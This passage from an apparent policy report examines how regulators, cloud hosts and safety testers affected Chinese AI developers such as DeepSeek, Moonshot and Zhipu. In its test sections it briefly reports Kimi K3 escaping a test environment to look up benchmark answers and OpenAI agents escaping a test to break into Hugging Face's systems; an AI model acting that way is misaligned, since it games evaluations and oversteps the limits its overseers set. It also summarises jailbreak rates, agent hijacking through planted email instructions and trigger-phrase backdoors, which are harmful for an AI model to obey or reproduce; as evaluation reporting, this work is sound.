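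NOVA AI and the French developer Mistral made similar commitments to the AGCM about warnings. The authority was therefore applying a general rule to chatbots, and DeepSeek's response is some evidence of how it treats consumer law as well as how it handles suspicion of Chinese companies.

### Where the cases stand

| Regulator | Main demand | DeepSeek's response | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
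| Italy, data protection | Explain its use of data, then stop processing Italian users' data | Denied that EU law applied; withdrew the app but left the website open | Ban in force in March 2026 |
| South Korea, data protection | Stop unnecessary data sharing, offer choices, rewrite the privacy policy | Admitted fault, left the app stores and made the main changes | Listed as concluded in November 2025 |
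| Greece, data protection | Appoint a GDPR representative | Appointed one within a week | Closed on this point in May 2025 |
| Berlin, data protection | Leave the app stores, end unlawful transfers or meet the GDPR's conditions | Did not comply | App still in German stores in January 2026 |
| Italy, competition and consumers | Warn users clearly about false answers | Gave binding commitments | Closed in December 2025; warnings in place by spring 2026 |

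Sources disagree about whether Italy's ban on DeepSeek was lifted. *Artificial intelligence*, by the consumer advice centre ECC-Net Italia, says that DeepSeek's service returned after the company took corrective measures. Christakis and Raj found the ban still in force in January 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found the same in March. The two 2026 accounts are later and more detailed, and the advice centre's description better fits what happened to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.

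The consumer case looks odd because the AGCM settled how DeepSeek should warn users in Italy while the Garante's order still forbade the company to process their data. In January 2025 DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market. Eight months later it offered the AGCM a version of its terms for people in Italy, and the AGCM accepted the offer.

The evidence that the South Korean case has ended comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, which dates the conclusion to 27 November 2025, when the PIPC presented its findings in a competition for good public administration. The PIPC evidently regarded the case as a success, but a competition submission is weaker evidence than an inspection report would be. It does not establish, for example, that DeepSeek deleted every prompt it had sent to Volcano.

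### Which safety practices changed

Almost all the changes DeepSeek made concern data protection or consumer warnings. In South Korea, it changed more than the wording of its policies. It stopped a data transfer to another company, gave users control over whether their data is used for training, and started checking users' ages. In Europe, it mainly rewrote its policies, appointed a representative and promised warnings.

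The cases had little effect on the kind of documentation the AI Act requires. The Garante asked what data DeepSeek trained its models on but did not get an adequate answer. DeepSeek's later privacy policy says that the company may train on personal information from online sources, but not which sources it uses or how it filters them.

Model behaviour came up only in the AGCM case, and DeepSeek's promise there concerned accuracy. It did not undertake to refuse more dangerous requests.

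None of these cases shows a change in how DeepSeek assesses or controls severe risks. The closest example comes from South Korea, where DeepSeek repaired access controls around its development systems, but those controls do little to prevent misuse of models whose weights it publishes. The regulators were enforcing privacy and consumer law and made no demands about severe risks, so the cases do not show how DeepSeek would have responded to such demands.

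### Why DeepSeek treated regulators differently

Christakis and Raj call DeepSeek's behaviour "selective engagement", meaning that it cooperated with regulators that had real leverage in markets it cared about and treated others as obstacles to manage. They say a critic could call this forum-shopping, while a more generous reader could see a small company choosing where to focus. They suggest several causes, and the dates of the cases support some more than others.

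The PIPC could make credible threats because it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay. DeepSeek had trained on Korean users' prompts without offering them a choice, so it had reason to worry about a similar order.

European regulators have achieved less through enforcement. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's article, the fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of a generative AI service. It was still in force when DeepSeek sent its dismissive reply to the Garante, so the company was defying a regulator that had fined its best-known rival only weeks before. DeepSeek had no registered representative in Italy or South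 Korea at the time, and it is not clear that South Korea could have collected a fine more easily. The PIPC has since imposed a record fine of 624.681 billion won on the retailer Coupang over data breaches, which may influence other companies but came too late to affect DeepSeek's choices in early 2025.

Rules on local representation explain less. In April 2025 South Korea began to require foreign companies with a business unit in the country to use it as their representative, whereas the GDPR lets them hire an outside firm. A company's own office is easier to hold responsible, but DeepSeek had admitted fault, left the app stores and added the training opt-out before this rule took effect. In Europe, having a representative did not make DeepSeek much more cooperative. It appointed Prighter as its representative on 28 May, and a month later it still had not done what Berlin's regulator had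 asked.

Market value is a better explanation for the Italian and Korean cases. DeepSeek's app left the app stores in both countries, but the company worked to bring it back only in South Korea. OpenAI's experience in Italy in 2023 also supports this explanation. When the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks within weeks, and the Garante lifted the ban. The Garante evidently had enough leverage over a company that wanted to operate in Italy, but DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not want to operate there.

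DeepSeek's income from South Korea and from individual European countries is not public, so there is no measure of each market's value to the company that is independent of its cooperation with regulators. The app's availability also differed. DeepSeek had never left the German app stores, so it could ignore the Berlin commissioner without losing anything. In South Korea it had already withdrawn the app, and it lost potential new users each month it went without the PIPC's approval.

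Christakis and Raj also note that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and that regulators in many countries contacted it at once. This could explain why the company sent Italy a poor reply, written in a day, and why it did not answer the AGCM in April. It does not easily explain why Europeans had no clear training opt-out at the end of 2025, because DeepSeek had built one for South Korea nine months earlier and had revised its European privacy policy in the meantime.

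The regulators' demands also differed, which may matter as much as any difference between the regulators. The Greek authority wanted a representative, and the AGCM wanted warnings. The PIPC gave DeepSeek a longer list, but none of the recommendations that Christakis and Raj describe required it to move its servers out of China. Berlin wanted DeepSeek to guarantee German users' data a level of protection equivalent to the EU's, although the commissioner held that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data in China. DeepSeek could not achieve that by rewriting a policy, and it might have had to store European data outside China. It refused Berlin's demand but met the specific demands from Seoul, Athens and Rome, which were easier to meet.

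A European order to provide the training opt-out would help distinguish between these explanations. The feature already exists, so DeepSeek could comply easily. If it did so within a few weeks, as it did with the Greek order, the vagueness or burden of earlier European demands would explain much of its resistance. If it refused, the more likely explanation would be that it thought it had too little to lose in Europe to comply.

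## Commercial evidence: what Western cloud hosts and business customers require

Western companies can put pressure on a Chinese developer without waiting for a regulator. Microsoft can leave a model out of its catalogue, and a bank can refuse to buy any service built on it. But the big American cloud hosts mostly do the safety work themselves or leave it to their customers. The developer often supplies only the weights, a licence and a description of the model.

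### How DeepSeek-R1 reached three American clouds

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon were both offering it by the end of the month.

Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for business customers. In its announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft said the model had undergone red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), automated tests of its behaviour, and security reviews, but gave no results. This work took at most eleven days, which is long enough to run standard tests and look for obvious security flaws, but not to find out in any depth how much the model could help a skilled attacker. Microsoft also added a content filter that customers could turn off.

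Amazon left more of the safety work to its customers. From 30 January, businesses could deploy R1 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, and in March Amazon began to run the model for them. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* "strongly" recommends adding the company's filter, Guardrails, but customers have to set it up and choose what it blocks, for example any prompt containing the word "politics". Amazon also offered customers tools to test R1 for accuracy or toxic language. In August 2026, AWS's *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock* still only recommended the filter.

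Google began running R1 for its customers on 17 July 2025, as Nardini and Bhagwat (2025), in *Build with more flexibility*, announced.

DeepSeek did not have to agree to any of these listings, because its MIT licence lets anyone sell access to R1. Because the hosts made different choices, the same weights could produce different results on different services. Azure's filter might block a violent request that would get through on Amazon if the customer had not set up Guardrails. Anyone who tests R1 on a cloud service may therefore be measuring the host's filter as well as DeepSeek's model.

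### What the security checks look for

Before listing its highest-profile models, Microsoft scans them for malware hidden in their files, known and new software vulnerabilities, signs that they could run unauthorised code or contact outside networks, and tampering with their layers. Customers can see on a model's catalogue page that it has passed. HiddenLayer, a security company, supplies the scanner, according to Dang, one of its vice-presidents.

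Microsoft gave R1 more scrutiny than most models, having experts examine its source code and red teams attack it. The company acknowledged that no scan can find every malicious action, and told customers to base their trust mainly on their view of the developer.

The scans are better at finding malicious files than harmful model behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into the weights. A model might write secure software until a particular phrase appears in the request, and then insert a flaw. A malware scanner would miss this because the files contain no malicious code.

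A model can also pass all four scans and still be very good at hacking, since the scans do not measure what it could do for a malicious user. Red teaming could measure this, but only if the testers look for it.

### Who does the work

Microsoft's catalogue has more than 1,900 models, far too many to examine as closely as R1. Microsoft sells some itself and reviews those against its responsible AI standards. Most come from partners and the wider community, and are "typically validated by providers themselves". This leaves some of the testing to developers, but Microsoft's overview of the catalogue does not specify any tests they must run.

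When Microsoft runs a language model for customers, its default filter screens for harmful content such as hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm. Customers can turn the filter off. They also lose it if they connect through a different API without adding the filter separately, or if they run the model on machines rented from Microsoft. A filter designed for such content may not recognise a polite technical question about a pathogen as dangerous.

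The developer sets the licence terms. In some cases it also sets the price and chooses the countries in which Microsoft may sell pay-per-token access. A Chinese developer with that choice could leave a market whose rules it dislikes.

| Requirement | Who usually does the work | What the developer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Security scans | Host, with an outside firm's scanner | Nothing, unless the scan finds a fault |
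| Red teaming and behaviour tests | Host for the models it sells itself; developer for many others | Nothing, if the host accepts the results |
| Content filter | Host or customer | Nothing |
| Licence and model description | Developer | It may have to write clearer terms or documents |
| Data location and security certificates | Host | Nothing |

### When the host changes the model

Hosts can also alter a model themselves. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company had changed R1 "to remove the harmful side effects". He gave no technical details, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use*. Smith spoke of changing the code, but a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so Microsoft would probably have had to train it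 further. He may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of R1 that Microsoft had published the month before. The version that DeepSeek itself offered for download did not change.

At the same hearing, Smith said that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app and kept the app out of its store. He was worried about data going to China and about answers that resembled Chinese propaganda, as Alper reported for Reuters. Microsoft dealt with these concerns by running the model on its own servers and altering it, so it did not need DeepSeek to change anything.

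A customer that dislikes how its data is handled can move an open-weight model to a different host, which weakens commercial pressure on any open-weight developer. With a closed model, the customer has to persuade the developer or buy something else.

### Chinese models on offer in late 2026

By late 2026, American hosts carried many more Chinese models. Microsoft's price lists included several versions of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek models up to V4 Pro and V4 Flash. On 5 November, Microsoft (2026) added Kimi K3.1 Pro and noted that its catalogue also had models from MiniMax and Qwen.

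Microsoft talked about safety when it listed R1, but its announcement of K3.1 Pro does not mention red teaming, safety tests or filters. The announcement covers the model's uses and price, and advises customers to compare the quality of its work, its reliability with long documents and the cost of each successful task. Microsoft may have tested the model anyway, since it promises an internal review of every model it sells directly. It listed K3.1 Pro a day after the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, which may have left little time for testing, though Moonshot could have given Microsoft a copy earlier. Perhaps Microsoft felt it had to talk about safety with R1 because that model arrived amid so much suspicion, and by November 2026 new Chinese models had become routine.

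Five days later Microsoft (2026) offered the same model through Fireworks for about a tenth less. Fireworks runs the model, and Microsoft handles deployment and governance. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention safety tests either.

Google Cloud scheduled 16 open models for removal from its managed service on 21 October. Twelve were Chinese, including R1 and every Qwen model on the service. The other four included models from OpenAI and Meta, so Google was probably removing models because they were old, not because they were Chinese. In October, Google Cloud's *Use open models* listed 14 Chinese models, of which only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 were not scheduled for removal. Customers can still run the other 12 on Google's machines, but they have to manage the models themselves.

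| Host | Chinese models in late 2026 | Terms that affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen models | Internal review of models it sells itself; default filter on language models it runs, which customers can turn off |
| Amazon | DeepSeek models and Kimi K3 | Filter recommended; customer sets it up |
| Google | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.2 as managed models | Google's certificates cover the platform; questions about a model go to its developer |
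| Fireworks, through Microsoft | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models | Microsoft's purchasing, compliance and security systems |

### Certificates, data location and indemnity

A large company's purchasing department usually wants proof that a supplier protects data. It may also ask where the data will stay and who pays if something goes wrong. Suppliers often use one of three documents to show that they protect data.

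| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant examines a service company's security controls. The company can add other subjects, such as privacy and availability. A "Type 2" report covers how well the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a system for managing information security: it assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects faults. |
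| ISO 42001 certificate | The company has a similar system for managing AI. It assigns responsibility, assesses how its AI could affect people, and manages the risks. |

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are about protecting information, so they don't cover how a model answers dangerous requests.

ISO 42001, published in 2023, is closer to AI safety, but it certifies a company's management system rather than a model. The standard does not set a minimum score on refusal tests or a limit on the hacking ability of released models. Preparing for the audit could still lead a developer to assess risks it had ignored, but outsiders would have trouble seeing this because the certificate does not include the results of those assessments.

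Certificates also apply only to the services and offices they name. Alibaba and Tencent both hold ISO 27001 certificates for their cloud businesses, which matter to customers of those clouds but provide little assurance about a copy of Qwen running on a German company's own machines.

If a customer uses an American host, the host's certificates matter more than the developer's. Google states that its platform's certifications still apply when customers use open models there, and refers questions about a model itself to the model card or the publisher. The auditors of a German bank running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Google's service, for example, could rely on Google's certificates for server security, but would have to check the model card or ask DeepSeek to find out how the model was tested. Fireworks AI likewise advertises its Chinese models as coming with Azure's compliance and security. A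 start-up such as Moonshot can therefore reach customers who require certificates through these hosts, and needs certificates of its own mainly to sell those customers its API directly.

Cloud hosts also solve much of the data problem. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all promise not to pass customers' prompts to the model's developer. DeepSeek never provided the protection that Berlin's regulator demanded for German users' data, but a German company can keep its data away from DeepSeek by using one of these hosts. The company still has to check where its data is stored and processed. When Amazon began to run R1 for customers, it used only American data centres. Google stores data in the region a customer chooses but may process it elsewhere.

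An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses, for example if a newspaper sues a customer because a chatbot copied its articles. DeepSeek's model comes under the MIT licence, which provides it "as is", with no warranty, and rules out claims against the developer. According to Microsoft's overview, other companies' models remain under their own terms, so a customer that wants an indemnity for DeepSeek's model would have to negotiate one with the host.

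### Why companies choose Chinese models

The main attractions of Chinese models are price and control. According to Huxiu's commentary, the software company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4. Floxy, an Estonian company, saved about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3.

With savings this large, a company can use a cheap model and still afford to make its service safe. If Lindy had been spending $100,000 a month, its new bill would be $5,000. It could spend another $20,000 a month on filters and testing and still save 75%. Nothing in the commentary indicates whether Lindy did so. Such spending would be a sensible way to buy safety, but the money would go to a host or a testing company and give DeepSeek no reason to change its model.

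European companies also worry about losing access to American models. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. Washington later withdrew the controls, but European customers had seen that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. A supplier cannot do this to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

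Huxiu's commentator sees the same reasoning in Siemens' decision to build Qwen into its industrial software, because Qwen lowers Siemens' costs and lets the company keep the model and its data in Europe. Siemens may also have had other reasons, such as wanting a product that appeals to Chinese manufacturers. It could ask Alibaba for more than most customers could, because it has a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business and its name is on the finished product. If Siemens did ask for safety tests or changes to Qwen, neither company has mentioned this when promoting the partnership.

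Some European experts doubt that Chinese models can provide lasting independence. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the research institute Bruegel, thinks these models are more attractive to Europe than ever but warns against depending on them. China is considering export limits of its own, which could stop new versions from reaching Europe even if existing versions kept working.

These accounts come from companies that chose Chinese models, so they leave out any that rejected them on safety grounds. Some adopters may also not have considered the risks. In October, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that regulators feared companies were exposing themselves to risk without realising it, partly because other "open-source" software can rely on Chinese AI. Companies that don't know they are using a model such as Qwen can't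 make requests of its developer, Alibaba.

### Moving to Singapore

A Chinese developer can also try to reassure foreign customers by having them deal with a company based outside China. MiniMax has its headquarters in Shanghai but supplies M3 in the EU through the Singapore company Nanonoble. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, went further and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

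A Singapore company lets customers sign a contract with a business outside China, and perhaps settle disputes in a court they trust more. If it also keeps their data outside China, it may answer some of Smith's objections to DeepSeek's app. But Chinese law still applies to any staff and parent company that remain in China, and relocating does not change how a model is trained or tested. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude and Qwen, so its move could hardly have changed how a Chinese laboratory handled severe risks. Companies also have other reasons to move, such as attracting foreign investors.

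### Whether customers' demands reached the developers

The training-content summary that MiniMax published for its EU customers is the best example of customers' needs changing what a developer did. Those customers wanted the summary because of EU law, so it resulted from both legal and commercial pressure. It fits the general pattern of customer demand leading developers to produce documents, since a host can filter a model's answers itself but can't describe training data it has never seen.

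There is no equally good example for severe risks. The most plausible candidate is Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data.

Moonshot had recently gained a stronger reason to care what hosts thought. On 21 September Amazon added Kimi K3 to Bedrock under an agreement to share revenue with Moonshot (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*). Moonshot was pursuing similar deals with several other foreign hosts, which would pay it based on how much their customers used its models. DeepSeek had no such agreement to lose when Amazon listed R1 under the MIT licence.

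Payments from hosts could be significant. At Microsoft's price for K3.1 Pro, a trillion output tokens cost $11.5 million. If a host paid Moonshot 10% of that, a share chosen only for illustration, Moonshot would earn $1.15 million. A developer with many such contracts would have foreign income to lose even if it closed its own service abroad, and a host could make safety tests a condition of payment.

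But little evidence connects these deals with the removal of hacking data. Moonshot announced the removal about a month after the Amazon agreement, so the agreement could have prompted it, but Chinese officials had proposed controls on hacking technology only a week before the announcement. Microsoft's announcement of K3.1 Pro does not mention the removal, although it would have been an obvious selling point if Microsoft had asked for it. Moonshot also has a similar revenue agreement with Alibaba's cloud platform, so any influence from cloud hosts could also be domestic.

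A host would have more reason to make demands if it used a Chinese model in its own products. In July, Microsoft was considering Kimi K3 for some Copilot requests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models then handled, according to TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly evaluates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Copilot* (2026). Customers would blame Microsoft for a dangerous answer from Copilot, whereas a customer that picks Kimi from a catalogue has accepted much of the responsibility. But Microsoft could retrain the model itself, as it did with R1, and would need Moonshot's help mainly for problems that are hard to fix later, such as hacking skills learned early in training, or for evidence of how Moonshot had tested the model.

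## Model tests: whether safety behaviour has changed

If foreign customers and governments were making Chinese models safer, newer models should refuse more harmful requests than older ones and be harder to turn against their users. Tests since early 2025 show some progress. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refuses plainly worded dangerous requests, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resists many well-known attacks. But testers who tried harder could still get V4-Pro to answer almost anything, and Chinese models have become much better at hacking despite their developers' precautions. None of the tests links an improvement to foreign demand.

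### DeepSeek in 2025

The main government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured ability, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also gives results for two kinds of attack.

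CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). R1-0528 responded to 94% of these requests, and the American models to 8%.

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio does not show how often hijacking succeeded, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

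R1-0528 was the most secure of DeepSeek's three models on both tests, although V3.1 came out about three months later. DeepSeek's models therefore did not become steadily safer during 2025, even as the company was dealing with European and South Korean regulators. The regulators' demands concerned privacy and consumer warnings.

CAISI is not neutral. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so it did not test any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Still, a gap of 94% to 8% is hard to explain by the choice of questions, and an earlier test by the technology company Cisco had a similar result. CSIS's *Delving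 into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's model did not block a single harmful prompt in that test.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. The evaluation covered only ability and cost. The clearest safety results come from *Security Stress Test*, in which researchers at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI asked V4 Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

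V4-Pro blocked all of the researchers' direct requests. When they used three attack strategies, 98% to 100% of their attempts succeeded in every subject. The attacks also left the model nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding as before, although a jailbreak can damage a model's reasoning so much that its answers are of little use.

This result and Cisco's came from different questions and methods, so together they don't show that DeepSeek's models went from blocking nothing to blocking everything. FAR.AI combined several attacks, so its 98% to 100% is not evidence of a decline from CAISI's 94% either. The safest conclusion is that V4-Pro has learned to refuse obvious requests, but a determined user can still get around its refusals.

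A developer would have reason to train a model this way if it wanted to satisfy an official, journalist or customer who asks a short list of test questions. But Chinese officials can ask such questions as easily as European officials can.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in much more detail. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI compared it with American models and other Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

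CAISI tested for hijacking in a simulated workspace of emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each task. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran a program that keeps devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones.

GLM-5.2's answers to harmful requests were more mixed. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, though much more often than the American ones.

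Any company, Chinese or foreign, that lets an agent read its email has reason to care about hijacking, because it would be the victim. It has less reason to care whether the same model would give a stranger information about a pathogen. GLM-5.2's results fit what customers would be expected to ask for, but they don't show whether those customers were foreign.

Part of the gap between the Chinese and American models in these tests may come from filters. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, and the Chinese models without any, because that is how they would run on a customer's own machine. The comparison is therefore a fairer test of what customers would use than of how well each developer trained its model. Because operators can train refusals away, CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

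In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or break into a simulated company network. The break-in had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Nobody was defending the network, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company.

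### The results by date

| Date | Tester | Model | Harmful requests | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Cisco, cited by CSIS | DeepSeek | Blocked none | Not reported |
| September 2025 | CAISI, in NIST's summary | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Responded to 94% with a common jailbreak | 12 times as likely as American models |
| 2026, after V4's release in April | FAR.AI, in *Security Stress Test* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Blocked all direct requests; 98–100% of attacks succeeded | Not reported |
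| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused most malicious hacking requests, but no exploit-building tasks | No public attack succeeded |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Did not refuse exploit building or network attacks | Not reported |

The rows do not form a trend, because they cover three developers and each tester chose its own questions. CAISI measured both R1-0528's 94% and GLM-5.2's high refusal rate, but the models come from different companies and the attacks had changed. If CAISI had tested GLM models in both years, the improvement would be much better evidence that safety behaviour had changed.

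Even results from the same benchmark can differ. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in early July, with a margin of 0.9 points. It scored 24% in the joint assessment later that month.

Different benchmarks can produce even larger gaps. K3 did not gain full control of the software in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. On Moonshot's own test, where success also means running any code the attacker chooses, K3 solved a third of the tasks, but Moonshot used different software and gave the model a hint. A developer's own hacking score therefore can't substitute for a government's.

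### Tests of compliance with EU and Chinese rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, gave the same 4,435 questions to 24 models, including successive versions from Zhipu and Moonshot. The researchers used 13 laws and guidelines, nine from China and four from the EU, including the AI Act and the GDPR. AI models helped generate the questions, and legal experts reviewed them.

Each question contains a legal problem that a model could miss. A user might ask a "financial assistant" to recommend a risky investment outright, or reveal halfway through a conversation that they are a child. A grading model then checks how many required points the answer covers and how many prohibitions it respects:

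score = 60% × share of required points covered + 40% × share of prohibitions respected

An answer that covers three of five required points and breaks one of four prohibitions gets 36 + 30 = 66.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM 5.1: 42.5 | GLM 5.2: 53.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 55.5 | Kimi K2.6: 55.5 |

Human legal experts averaged 72.8 on a small sample of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 79.3 on the full set. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32.9. An answer that contains nothing prohibited gets at least 40 even if it misses every required point, so V4 Pro's answers must often have contained something prohibited.

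Zhipu's improvement was large, and much of it was in privacy. On questions with a disguised privacy risk, its score rose from 32.7 to 59.8, while its score for disguised risks to social values barely changed. The published results do not show whether the privacy gain reflects European influence. China's Personal Information Protection Law was also among the 13 sources, and the scores do not separate questions based on Chinese law from those based on EU law.

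The gain may also have little to do with regulation. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better at spotting these risks, so Zhipu could have raised its score just by building a better model. Moonshot also had foreign users, but its score did not change. A company may also breach the GDPR even if its model can recognise such breaches.

The Qwen results can't be used to measure change over time because they come from different classes of model. Qwen 3.7-Max, a flagship, scored 55.4, and an older Qwen model, a small one with 30 billion parameters, scored 31.1.

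### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer changing a model to limit a severe risk. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. As Moonshot added training, it noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in its training data and practice tasks, then removed that material and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

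Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for four models.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
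|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Moonshot did not release the version that scored 90.5%. Without the data removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points over K3, which people could already download. With it, the score rose by 47.7 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain.

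The effect may be even less certain. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks, or a multiple such as 42. If it had 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be luck. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

Comparing a model with and without one change is still a good way to find out what the change did, and few developers publish such results. With enough tasks, the comparison could show that removing the data made the model worse at hacking, but not why Moonshot removed it.

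### Moonshot's reasons

Moonshot said K3.1 Pro met its aim of not extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, because the model still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually.

This explanation, as Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne report it, does not mention foreign customers, foreign governments or Chinese authorities. Moonshot did measure its model against other companies' models. By its own figures, the version with the hacking data would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, and the version it released came just below. The cut was about as large as Moonshot's stated aim required.

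Moonshot may not have stated all its reasons for removing hacking data. Foreign governments had given it a reason in July, when UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards allowed people to use it to develop attacks. K3 drew more scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Washington had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, but removing hacking data would not have addressed that accusation.

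Something similar happened at Zhipu. CAISI reported on 8 July that GLM-5.2 helped with exploit building, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. Zhipu said it had added safeguards against malicious requests and was limiting the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also delayed publishing the weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

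Two developers therefore each took precautions against hacking in a new model within about three months of criticism from a foreign government's testers. This is the strongest evidence in the tests that foreign governments may have influenced severe-risk work, but it is still weak. Both new models were much better at hacking than their predecessors, which would have given their developers a reason to act even if CAISI had published nothing. Zhipu reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, more than double what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. The whole industry was also worried about hacking that summer, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

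Chinese officials may also have influenced Moonshot. On 16 October, they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot made a similar distinction when it cited the dangers of open weights to justify its precautions. But it launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the proposal, which was hardly enough time to remove the data, retrain the model and test it. If the draft rules influenced the decision, Moonshot probably knew about them in advance. This is possible, since officials had talked to technology companies about limiting foreign access to models.

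Moonshot also had a version of K3.1 Pro with the hacking data, at least for testing. If it had removed that data only for foreign markets, it might have finished that version and sold it in China. None of the accounts mentions a separate Chinese version, which fits both Moonshot's explanation that it was worried about open weights in general and a wish to avoid trouble in China.

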